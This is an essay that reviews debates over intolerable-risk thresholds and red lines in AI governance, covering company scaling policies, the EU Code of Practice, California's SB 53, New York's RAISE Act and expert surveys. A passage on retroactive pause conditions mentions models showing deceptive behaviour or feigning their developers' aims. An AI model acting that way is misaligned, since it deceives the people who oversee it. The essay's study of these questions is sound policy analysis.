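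In *We're not ready* (2023), Karnofsky promoted scaling policies even though he would have paused AI development worldwide at once if it had been up to him. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10% and 90% if developers built sufficiently advanced AI relatively soon and on something like the current path. He promoted scaling policies because he thought many more people could support them than an immediate pause. Agreeing that some conditions would justify a pause, he wrote, is different from agreeing that "they're the only such conditions". He also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in the company.

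Christiano likewise thought that a durable global pause, including one on computing hardware, would reduce risk more than scaling policies could. He preferred to have both options available, since scaling policies could get "most of the benefit" and appeal to people with a wider range of beliefs. He thought it defensible for companies to continue at the level of risk in 2023, as long as they had a good enough plan for detecting and responding to any increase. That view is closer to HSE's idea of toleration than to taking no position on the risks below a threshold.

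Karnofsky acknowledged the risk that governments would treat the policies as sufficient, or simply write them into law. But he expected the industry's standards to become a minimum for regulation if there was strong political support for tougher rules. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that 11 other companies adopted frameworks like Anthropic's and that these frameworks became a foundation for regulation. This is consistent with his hope that voluntary standards would lead to law, but also with his worry that lawmakers would copy what companies had already chosen.

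A company can also lower a minimum it set voluntarily. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped many of its earlier commitments, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Karnofsky supported the change and now thinks the strategy of making specific commitments was a mistake.

Agreement on an extreme case may also weaken as the case gets closer. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, imagines conditions for a pause that someone might have written in 2020. One is that AI shows what looks like deceptive behaviour or pretends to share its developers' aims. Models have since done this, or nearly done it, and the post argues that companies should therefore pause. Nobody broke a promise, because the post sets the condition with hindsight. But the example points to a weakness in the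 strategy. A sceptic who signs because they think the capability has a 1% chance of arriving expects to give up almost nothing. If it does arrive, they have to do what they agreed to, which gives them a strong reason to argue that the condition hasn't quite been met.

### Where the reply needs a further duty

The reply that thresholds are only a minimum defeats, as a matter of logic, the objection that they give permission. But the public, courts and developers might still treat a limit as permission in practice. To answer that worry, defenders have to show that some further duty actually applies to a model below the limit.

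The reply that thresholds are only a minimum is strong for harms that older laws already cover, but much weaker for the new dangers that thresholds are meant to address. For example, two models might both fall below a threshold for help with chemical weapons. One generates sexual images of children, which is a crime in many countries, so the developer can't excuse it by pointing to the weapons threshold. The other makes a novice slightly, but not substantially, better at planning a chemical attack. Often no specific law forbids releasing that model, and the developer's own policy may require nothing beyond staying below the threshold. A victim might sue for negligence, but would have to trace the attack back to the model.

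Adding a duty below the limit would fix this, but it would also make agreement harder. In the Carnegie Endowment paper, Karnofsky recommends his example partly because it would reduce the risk "without affecting models lacking the tripwire capability". The sceptic is willing to sign for the same reason. Suppose the commitment also required $150 million of safety work on every model, dangerous or not. If the sceptic sees no other benefit in that work, an expected gain of $80 million becomes an expected loss of $70 million, because the new cost doesn't depend on p. The person who puts p at 50% would still sign. A limit is thus easier to agree on because it requires nothing of developers whose models stay below it, which is also why it is open to the permission objection.

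Defenders can avoid the conflict by separating the two questions. Governments could agree on the extreme cases now and pass a duty to reduce smaller risks later, perhaps with a different coalition. This is a reasonable political strategy, and each step would improve on having no rule. Until the later law passes, though, critics are right that developers have little legal reason to reduce new risks that fall below the threshold.

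The way campaigners promote red lines gives critics more evidence. The FAQ of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* says that red lines would prevent severe risks "while allowing safe innovation to continue". Pillay (2025), in *The time for AI self-regulation is over*, describes the proposed lines as narrow prohibitions and "not a blanket moratorium on AI innovation". CIVICUS titled its interview with a supporter *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*. These assurances don't strictly permit anything, since "safe innovation" leaves open which models are safe. But they are meant to persuade governments and companies that most of their work can go on, and people they persuade may well conclude that anything outside the red lines is allowed.

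Campaigners could add that staying within the red lines doesn't settle whether a system should be released. This wouldn't weaken their argument, but it might lose them some of the supporters the assurances were meant to win.

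## The objection that thresholds draw attention from present-day harms

A government could forbid intolerable risks, add a duty to reduce smaller ones, and still overlook harms it hadn't listed. Critics say the harms AI causes now are being overlooked in this way. Company thresholds mostly cover weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape human control. These thresholds don't apply when a biased model denies someone a loan or a chatbot gives a patient false medical advice.

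Most of the critics were attacking talk of human extinction, or one particular policy, so the full case against thresholds is a reconstruction. It combines three claims: thresholds leave out present-day harms, they draw money and political effort away from those harms, and many of those harms build up too gradually for a threshold to catch. Any of these claims could be true without the others, and each needs different evidence.

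### What the thresholds leave out

Some advocates of thresholds concede the point about scope. Raman and colleagues found that the frameworks of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all covered CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy, but only some considered persuasion or deception. Their own first draft was similarly narrow, but in the final version they warn that keeping to this focus risks "over-indexing on specialized thresholds at the expense of tackling current AI hazards". They say it neglects the flaws of models already in use, especially when people combine them with smaller specialised tools. They say it also neglects long-term effects such as large-scale discrimination, and lets the industry avoid responsibility for them.

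Their workshops and a draft of the EU's code of practice had persuaded them that insidious harm was most likely to come from the cumulative effect of AI systems used in critical domains. Besides widening the scope, they added advice that went beyond testing capabilities, and wrote case studies. They still excluded environmental damage, although they noted in a footnote that it can't be dismissed.

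Adding more harms to the list of thresholds doesn't answer the objection that thresholds give permission, as Raman and colleagues' threshold for discrimination shows. A model reaches it when its results on bias tests exceed "acceptable industry standards" and the outcomes for different groups are substantially unequal. They suggest that a ratio between groups' outcomes of 0.8 to 1.2 typically indicates little disparity. Suppose a model approves 50% of loan applications from one group and 45% from an equally creditworthy second group. The ratio is 0.9, within that range. But if a million people in the second group apply, 50,000 fewer of them get loans than would at the first group's rate. The regular audits that Raman and colleagues also recommend might reveal this, but the threshold wouldn't count it as intolerable. The threshold also depends on industry standards, so it would loosen if the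 industry came to accept more bias.

### The EU's list of four risks

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, has a compulsory list of "systemic risks" that makers of the most advanced models must assess. These are risks large enough to affect the whole EU market. In the third draft, of March 2025, the drafters moved discrimination from the compulsory list to an optional one, as Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* noted. Only CBRN weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation remained compulsory.

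*Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter from the digital-rights group Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) and others, objected that the draft had also made action voluntary on child sexual abuse material and on intimate images shared without consent. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) pointed out that companies had to define an unacceptable level for each compulsory risk, but not for discrimination or privacy. CDT thought such a limit "would be crucial for fundamental rights risks". It was asking for more thresholds, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that thresholds inherently distract from such harms.

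The drafters relied on the AI Act's definition, which ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. They took this to exclude risks that weaker models also pose. If an old model and a new one are equally biased against women, the bias doesn't come from the new model's greater abilities, even if a hundred times as many employers use the new model. CDT replied that, under the Act, systemic risk grows with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. It also cited research in which larger models were better at understanding African-American English but more prejudiced against people who use it.

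The European Commission published the final Code in July 2025. According to the copy in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies must always assess the same four risks. They must also list other possible risks, drawing on examples such as discrimination, privacy, economic security and child sexual abuse material. But a risk on that list counts as systemic only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant effect on the EU market and can spread at scale. Wide reach is only a "contributing" characteristic. A company must therefore consider discrimination, but may conclude that it needs no further assessment.

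The drafters argued in the third draft that other laws would deal better with the risks they made optional. This is reasonable for some harms. A bank that uses a model to choose borrowers knows more about those borrowers than the model's developer does, and has its own legal duties to them. But CDT found large gaps in the other laws. The AI Act requires assessments of the impact on fundamental rights only from public authorities and certain private bodies. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. And a company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model has to manage only the risks it can reasonably reduce itself, which may not include bias in the model.

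The critics are therefore right that the Code treats discrimination and privacy as secondary. But manipulation is one of the Code's four compulsory risks, and it includes exploiting people on the basis of protected characteristics.

### Whether fear of catastrophe crowds out other worries

In 2023, critics often argued that talk of AI catastrophe distracted from present-day harms. *Big bang, low bar*, which disputes this charge, quotes a *Nature* editorial from that year urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Britain's House of Lords likewise warned that apocalyptic concerns must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. That paper also argues that a focus on extinction suits wealthy groups in the global North, and points to misinformation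 wars in Kenya that predate large language models.

If the objection holds for ordinary people, reading about extinction should make them less concerned about bias or job losses. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this in 2024. The participants were 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Some read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as an existential threat. Others read headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the tone would be the same across topics.

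The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. The table shows the headlines' effect on views of immediate harms, compared with the control group.

| Opinion about immediate harms | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is capable of causing them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| They are likely within ten years (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact would be significant (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

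Only the 0.18 rise in February was statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of hypotheses. The fall of 0.42 in May, the only result that supports the distraction charge, narrowly missed significance (P = 0.051). It didn't recur in June. The June figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which makes a fall as large as May's unlikely among Americans. But the June experiment had no British participants, who had made up half the May sample.

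In June, people in every group also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* treats the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems. The experiments measured reactions to a handful of headlines, not to years of news coverage. Participants also rated each kind of harm on its own scale and could give both a 9, so the ratings don't show which harm a minister would put first with only one slot left in the legislative timetable.

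### Budgets and agendas

Distraction would do the most damage if it diverted money and official time, which opinion experiments can't measure. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review from September 2026, likewise treats Hoes and Gilardi's findings as evidence against a simple effect on individuals that leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

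The EU's Code is at least a documented case of an agenda changing. Its drafters removed discrimination from the list of compulsory risks but kept CBRN weapons and loss of control. It isn't clear that fear of catastrophe was the reason. The drafters gave a legal explanation, while the human-rights group WITNESS, in *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, thought the private sector's interests had taken priority over civil society's requests. Companies usually prefer a shorter list of duties, so the drafters might have removed discrimination even if nobody had been worried about extinction.

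Staffing gives a rough idea of how work on catastrophic risk might compete with other work. When the Commission published the Code, the chairs of the safety chapter called for its AI Safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team implementing the AI Act to grow to 200, which would give the unit half the staff. But they wanted more people overall and didn't suggest taking them from other work. Regulators have also continued to pursue present-day harms. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, and the European Commission have both opened formal investigations into companies whose AI products generated sexualised deepfakes of children, according to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*.

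Thresholds take money from other work if they cost more than the new funding they attract. Suppose an agency with €20 million a year starts spending €8 million on testing models against thresholds. It will have €2 million more than before for everything else if public alarm about catastrophe brings in an extra €10 million, but €3 million less if the alarm brings in only €5 million. A proper test would track budgets, staff and enforcement cases before and after governments adopt thresholds, and compare them with those of governments that don't. Until someone does this, the claim that thresholds divert institutions from present-day harms is plausible but unproven, and the experiments on individuals don't refute it.

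### Harm that builds up gradually

A threshold works best when a model becomes too dangerous at an identifiable moment. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that even an existential catastrophe might have no such moment. On the usual "decisive" hypothesis, a superintelligent system causes a sudden disaster. On the "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society over years until an event it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

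Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, in which no AI system is an existential threat by itself. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, surveillance has destroyed trust in government, and criminals can break into household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments struggling with crises at home can't organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

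The scenario is a thought experiment, and Kasirzadeh doesn't estimate its probability. One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that shocks can spread fast, but it is weaker evidence for an irreversible collapse because the world recovered.

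Much depends on how fast societies repair the damage, which a simple model (not Kasirzadeh's) can show. Suppose AI does h units of damage to a society's institutions each year, and people repair a fraction r of the damage left over from the year before. Starting from zero, the damage after n years is

D = (h / r) × (1 − (1 − r)ⁿ).

Suppose h, the damage AI adds each year, is 2 units, and a major shock would be fatal once the accumulated damage passes 15. If people repair 10% of the accumulated damage each year, it passes 15 in the fourteenth year and keeps rising toward 20. If they repair 20%, it never exceeds 10. AI does the same harm each year in both cases, and no unusual event marks the fourteenth year. A limit of 3 units a year on new damage would never be reached in either case.

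In this account, the limit must apply to the condition of the whole society, which a developer can't measure by testing its own model. Kasirzadeh therefore proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. Strict central controls on the most advanced AI would continue alongside them. Kasirzadeh doesn't reject thresholds for social harms, but says setting one would take evidence of past trends, advice from a wide range of experts and regular updating.

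If the accumulative hypothesis is even partly right, the choice between present and future harms is less stark than the critics suggest. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) had already argued that the harm AI does to society today may make other existential risks worse. If so, even someone who cared only about preventing extinction would have a reason to worry about discrimination and misinformation.

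### A threshold for misinformation

Supporters have tried to show that thresholds can cover this kind of harm, and some expert opinion supports them. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts about limits set by a third party that trigger an immediate halt when a model breaches them. In each of four risk areas, including harmful bias and discrimination, between 51% and 78% agreed that these limits would effectively reduce risk. The researchers told them to assume competent regulators and good execution, so the results don't show that such limits would work in practice.

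Raman and colleagues go furthest with misinformation, meaning false content that people spread without intending to deceive. They wonder whether it is already too late to set a limit, and suggest that living with social media has made people more tolerant of falsehood. This is a problem for any threshold based on what society will accept. If people get used to a harm while regulators are still discussing it, the limit may be set at a level that would once have seemed outrageous.

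Raman and colleagues would estimate separately how often a model produces falsehoods and how much damage these do. For the first estimate, they would check whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 90% of the time when it is 90% confident. The damage depends on where people use the model, how far its errors spread and whether anyone can undo the consequences. Bad advice about house plants matters much less than equally bad advice about medicines. If both the model's uncertainty and the estimated risk are high, they would ban it from sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis or criminal sentencing, but they wouldn't necessarily stop its development.

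This is a sensible way to regulate, but the resulting limits still tolerate a lot of harm. Raman and colleagues give the example of a common health care standard of 95% reliability with 95% confidence. A product can meet it by passing 59 independent tests without a failure, because a product that fails more than 5% of the time would have less than a 5% chance of doing that (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.049). A medical chatbot that only just met the standard could give about 50,000 wrong answers in a million.

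The case study proposes a threshold that is narrower than the problem it describes. The threshold applies to misinformation that causes "immediate severe harms" and could do more damage by spreading quickly, such as false claims about vaccines during a pandemic. Yet much of the case study is about the slow loss of trust in media and public institutions, which is hard to attribute to one model. The case study acknowledges that causation is difficult to establish. It therefore shows that a threshold can cover the acute effects of misinformation, but it doesn't answer the objection about gradual harm.

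### Children's safety and human rights at the Athens Roundtable

A prohibition can avoid some of these problems because it doesn't always require anyone to measure a total. On 4 December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries met in London for a closed session of the Athens Roundtable, an annual conference on AI and the rule of law. They came from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society, and their task was to identify risks that nobody should ever permit. The Future Society, which organised the event, sorted their proposals into seven domains. Five were familiar from other debates about catastrophe: loss of control, CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous control of critical infrastructure, and autonomous weapons. The other two were manipulation and children's safety, and human rights and justice.

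Some of the red lines in those last two domains would be fairly easy to apply, because a regulator can identify a violation without estimating its effect on society. They would prohibit publicly available systems that can generate child sexual abuse material, and any use of AI to decide a criminal sentence or to monitor people because of their political beliefs. According to the session's report, the proposals gathered notable support but not full consensus. Still, they show that a list of unacceptable risks can include both bioweapons and violations of a defendant's rights.

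Other proposals would still depend on measurement. One would keep a system off the market if it could shift beliefs or create emotional attachments at a scale that threatened the autonomy of a large proportion of its users. Participants disagreed about what counts as "material" manipulation and pointed out that psychological harm is often delayed and varies from person to person. Several warned that systemic harms might never be addressed if the industry insists on "quantifiable evidence" before anyone acts.

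A rough calculation supports them. Suppose a companion chatbot has ten million teenage users and raises the proportion who become depressed in a year from 10% to 10.3%. That is 30,000 extra cases. But a trial would need about 160,000 teenagers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A company that tested the chatbot on 2,000 volunteers would probably find nothing and could honestly report that it had no evidence of harm.

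Acting without evidence also has drawbacks. Some participants feared that broad bans would restrict children's freedom of expression, or stop them learning to cope in a world full of AI. Others wanted standards for child-facing AI as strict as those for medicines. Developers would then have to demonstrate safety before release, but an effect of 0.3 percentage points would be no easier to detect in a small trial. Participants also called for compulsory monitoring after release. With millions of users, an effect that small might become detectable, as long as someone also collected data on similar teenagers who didn't use the chatbot.

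## The objection that developers judge their own compliance

Critics of thresholds object to self-certification because outsiders will struggle to tell an honest mistake from a deliberately weak test when the company that ran the test also chose the threshold and interpreted the result. For example, a company that tests a chatbot on too few people may find no harm and honestly call it safe, while another may choose a small trial because it expects to find nothing.

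Under self-certification, the developer sets the risk limit, tests the model, judges whether the result is within the limit, and decides whether to stop if it isn't. A government can take over one of these tasks and leave the others to the developer, as several recent laws have done.

### Who decides now

Under the Seoul commitments, each company makes all four decisions. It should consult outsiders, but they can't overrule it.

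California made some of this compulsory in September 2025 with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the thresholds the company uses to identify catastrophic risk, but the company chooses them. It may also loosen them later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, and nobody has to approve the justification.

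New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). From that date, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. This requirement resembles a licence, but the details that the statement must include, as listed in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, are the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and nothing about whether its models are safe. The office can ask for more information and make rules, so the filing could become more demanding.

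Companies that follow the EU's Code of Practice still define what level of each systemic risk they consider acceptable, but since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against them. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the model, including its source code. Under Article 93, it can require a company to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

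| Decision | Seoul commitments | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limit | The company, with outside advice | The company | The company, but the Commission can challenge it |
| Who tests the model | The company, with outsiders if it wishes | The company, which must disclose how far outsiders took part | The company, usually with outside evaluators if it follows the Code; the Commission may also test |
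| Who rules on the result | The company | The company, or a court if the state's attorney general sues | The company at first, then the Commission |
| Who can stop the developer | Only the company itself | Neither Act gives anyone this power on safety grounds | The Commission, for models on the EU market |

The Commission's power covers what companies sell in the EU, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The Commission may therefore be unable to act against a dangerous model that a company uses only in its own laboratory. The Code also lets a company go without outside evaluators in some cases, for example when it has looked for qualified ones and found none.

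The two American laws answer part of the permission objection. Both state that the duties they impose are in addition to any duties under other law. A company sued over a harmful model therefore can't claim that following its framework released it from the ordinary duty of care.

### Enforcing a company's own promises

SB 53 and the RAISE Act make it unlawful for a large developer to break its own framework. This improves on the Seoul commitments, under which a company that broke its word faced only criticism. But a company that makes precise promises takes on more legal risk than one that makes vague ones. Suppose one developer promises to halt if novices using its model complete more than 10% of a set of weapons tasks, while another promises to halt if it judges the risk to be severe. If novices complete 14% of the tasks with each model and both developers release their models anyway, a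 prosecutor can prove the first breach from a single test report, but to prove the second would have to show that the developer had judged the risk to be severe.

Neither law offers much protection against this. Both ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempt those made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. A company that sincerely believes a weak test is adequate will usually fall within the exemption.

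The penalties are also small. In California the maximum is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue. The New York State Senate text has the same maximum for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Let C be what a company gains by breaking its framework, F the fine and q the chance that the state finds out and wins. The fine deters the company only if

q × F > C.

Suppose that releasing a model a month early is worth $50 million to a company with annual revenue of $10 billion. California's $1 million fine for one violation wouldn't deter it even if q were 100%, and the company takes in that much in less than an hour. The EU's maximum fine for a company with €10 billion in turnover is €300 million, which would outweigh a gain of €50 million as long as q was above one in six. An order to withdraw the model would deter the company more, because it would take away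 the gain. Concern about reputation and losing staff also deters companies.

In California, q depends mostly on luck. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law includes no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The law's text supports this objection. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of serious incidents and summaries of companies' assessments of the risk from using their models internally, but it has no power under the law to inspect a model or repeat a test. The law does more to protect whistleblowers. Companies may not retaliate against safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and must give them an anonymous way to raise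 concerns internally.

After the Seoul summit, Matt Davies of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review* that companies have a stronger negotiating position than governments as long as the rules are voluntary, since nothing stops companies from leaving. He compared AI with medicines, where companies contribute to the testing rules but have never set the terms, and where a regulator can take a product off the market. Davies wanted governments to acquire such powers before they negotiated the details, since otherwise they might inherit rules that the industry had largely written. California did roughly what he feared in SB 53, which relies on the kind of framework that companies had already adopted voluntarily. The legislature's findings describe these frameworks as an industry best practice.

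### Whether engineers should set the limit

Better enforcement wouldn't satisfy critics who think companies shouldn't be the ones to choose the limit. Khlaaf and West make the fullest case for this view, mainly about military AI. They begin with the question "How safe is safe enough?", which they say a society has to answer before anyone can assess a machine. The society decides how much harm it will tolerate, which sets a threshold, and engineers then gather evidence on whether the machine meets it.

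They take this division of labour from the nuclear engineer Starr, who held that in a democracy the technologist's role ends once the risk has been quantified. He saw putting technical experts in charge of the decision as a sign of autocracy.

Starr's example of disability shows why the decision isn't purely technical. Suppose one accident disables one person for a year, and another disables 365 people for a day each. An engineer can report that both cause 365 days of disability. If only the total matters, the accidents are equally bad. But under what he called an individual value system, each further day of disability is worse for the same person than the last, so the first accident is worse. No measurement can settle which view is right. Starr thought autocracies and military organisations give too much weight to the total, and democracies use a mixture of both.

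Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have crossed the line Starr drew. Governments never agreed on tolerable levels of risk, so the developers chose their own and cited a race with China to justify moving fast. The developers also changed the meaning of established terms. In older industries, a safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets an existing limit. Khlaaf and West point out that Google DeepMind's framework instead describes using a safety case to set a robustness target, which means the company sets the target it has to meet.

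They contrast unquantified aims, such as not causing "large-scale catastrophe", with the standard reliability levels for industrial protection systems. At the strictest level, a system may fail at most about once in every 10,000 times it is needed, and an outsider can check whether it meets that limit.

This objection is compatible with having thresholds. Khlaaf and West complain that AI lacks thresholds with democratic backing, and they want civil society, legislatures and judges to establish them through new consensus-building bodies. These bodies would have to decide whose safety counts and how many deaths society accepts, a question Beck would probably have recoiled from.

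Starr did not apply his own principle strictly. Khlaaf and West note that he recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about 1 death per 10,000 people a year, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. So an engineer may propose a number if somebody accountable to the public can reject it. A company's published threshold would meet that condition if a legislature had to approve it, but no legislature currently approves these thresholds.

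Measuring risk and deciding how much to accept are also harder to keep separate for AI than for a reactor. Whoever estimates the chance that a model will help a terrorist must first choose which attackers to consider and how much to trust an untested safeguard. Those choices can shift the estimate by more than the gap between any limits in dispute. If companies keep making these choices, a publicly set threshold might change little.

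Timing is another problem. Khlaaf and West acknowledge that agreeing on tolerable risks can take years or decades, and companies will release many models in the meantime. Their dismissal of dangerous capabilities as speculative is also out of date, since models have now found and exploited previously unknown software flaws. But that makes their question about who decides more pressing, because the decisions now concern existing dangers.

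### What experts think

The best evidence of expert opinion is *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a study by the OECD, GovAI and Oxford researchers. It reports how people in government, business, universities and civil society responded to 98 statements in autumn 2024. The researchers invited 379 experts, and 166 took part, though not all answered every question. The scores below are averages on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

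| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| **Who should set thresholds** | |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels that include academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| **Who should verify whether a model exceeds them** | |
| Accredited third parties | 1.28 |
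| State actors | 0.89 |
| AI companies | 0.79 |
| Third-party auditors, accredited or not | 0.46 |

Of all 98 statements, the experts disagreed most with the statement that companies alone should set thresholds, which describes current practice. They agreed most that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56), and next most that conflicts of interest can influence how people set them (1.54). They also thought companies might play down risks to stay under a limit (1.44).

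Respondents were much more comfortable with companies checking their own models. The 0.79 for AI companies suggests that they objected more to companies choosing the limit than to companies doing some of the testing. It doesn't show that they endorsed self-certification, because they could agree with several statements at once, and many probably wanted both companies and outsiders to check.

The experts agreed less about stopping developers. They thought that a company should pause if its model crossed a red line (1.27). Their average score was zero on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically bar release, mainly because they didn't trust current estimates of risk. Private-sector respondents were also less keen than others on telling an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold (0.5 against 1.33). Self-interest may explain that difference, or people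 in companies may know more about the drawbacks.

Schuett and colleagues warn that the survey included no explicit question about whether thresholds are appropriate, and may have implied that they are desirable. Some participants questioned their appropriateness anyway. So the results show who experts would put in charge of a threshold, but not whether they think a threshold would work or be taken as permission.

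Most experts in the survey by Uuk and colleagues expected intolerable-risk thresholds to reduce risk, but the survey asked only about thresholds set by a third party, so companies can't cite it to support their own frameworks. The survey also doesn't show that experts expected thresholds to work because a third party would set them, since it didn't ask about company-set thresholds for comparison.

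Respondents rated outside testing more highly than outside limits. Between 62% and 87% thought independent audits before release would be effective, depending on the risk, and almost two-thirds included audits among their ten preferred measures. Some worried that companies' own assessments would be biased towards release. But internal arrangements such as board risk committees and audit teams scored between 59% and 79%, about as well as thresholds, so the experts didn't reject internal oversight altogether. Only 7.9% of respondents came from industry.

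### How independent an outside tester would be

Hiring an auditor doesn't make a test independent if the company can choose among auditors. Suppose a model is over the limit, but any one auditor has a 20% chance of missing this. If the company privately consults five and publishes only the most favourable report, the chance that at least one clears the model is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67, or about 67%.

The public would be misled two times in three even if every auditor were competent and honest. The same happens if a company runs five versions of its own test and reports one. This figure assumes that the auditors' mistakes are independent, and it would be lower if they all used the same method. Requiring somebody else to pick the auditor, or requiring the company to publish every report, would bring the figure back to 20%. SB 53 requires a company to summarise its risk assessments and disclose how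 far third parties took part, but it doesn't specify who picks them.

Adam Cantwell-Corn of Connected by Data, which campaigns for public involvement in decisions about data, told Computer Weekly about a subtler dependence on technology companies. The companies shape academic research by providing money and computing power that few others can match, and safety institutes then recruit people trained in this system. He called this an "insidious and pervasive form" of regulatory capture, in which regulators come to see the world as the industry does. He wanted governments to pay for expertise that doesn't rely on the companies, and to involve workers and affected communities. He also saw the voluntary commitments as a familiar tactic for holding off compulsory rules.

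Jamie Moles of the security firm ExtraHop was unimpressed by the companies' promises at the time, but he trusted politicians even less to regulate long-term problems they didn't fully understand. He preferred that the heads of AI companies say publicly what they would do and give concrete examples of when they had held back. His worry about governments is fair, but his proposal leaves companies free to choose which examples to publicise.

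### Trusting companies first

California adopted its present law, SB 53, after a stricter bill failed. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required third-party audits, a means of shutting models down, and liability for catastrophic harm, according to Lawfare. He then appointed a group of experts. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach, and SB 53 followed three months later. Newsom said that SB 53 "does a little, not enough", according to ARI.

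*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), gives the best defence of this approach. If governments act too early, the report argues, they may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait for evidence, serious harm may come first. Companies hold much of the relevant expertise, so the law lets them design their own risk management but requires them to disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies check what the companies say, and the evidence helps legislators write better laws later.

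The argument is strongest on testing. A regulator that wrote its own tests from scratch would probably produce worse ones than the people who built the model, and the model might be obsolete by the time the tests were ready. Compulsory disclosure also lets outsiders compare one company's threshold with another's, or ask why a company changed its own.

Expertise is a much weaker reason for letting companies set the limit. Knowing how a model works helps a company estimate the chance of a disaster, but gives it no special insight into how large a chance the public should bear. Defenders could reply that California has only postponed that decision until it knows more. Singer and colleagues say that SB 53 should not be the last step, and that the state needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure it learns enough about serious incidents.

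They write that the approach empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims, but under SB 53 those bodies mostly receive what companies send them. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the annual summaries that begin in 2027 will contain only anonymised and combined information. Until the state can test models itself or compel someone else to test them, the approach relies much more on trusting companies than on verifying their claims.

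The careers of the report's contributors illustrate how small the pool of experts is. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic, one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, and another writer now works for the California office that receives the companies' reports. Moves like these worried Cantwell-Corn, though they don't make the report wrong, and the last one may help the state.

### A standards body for the industry

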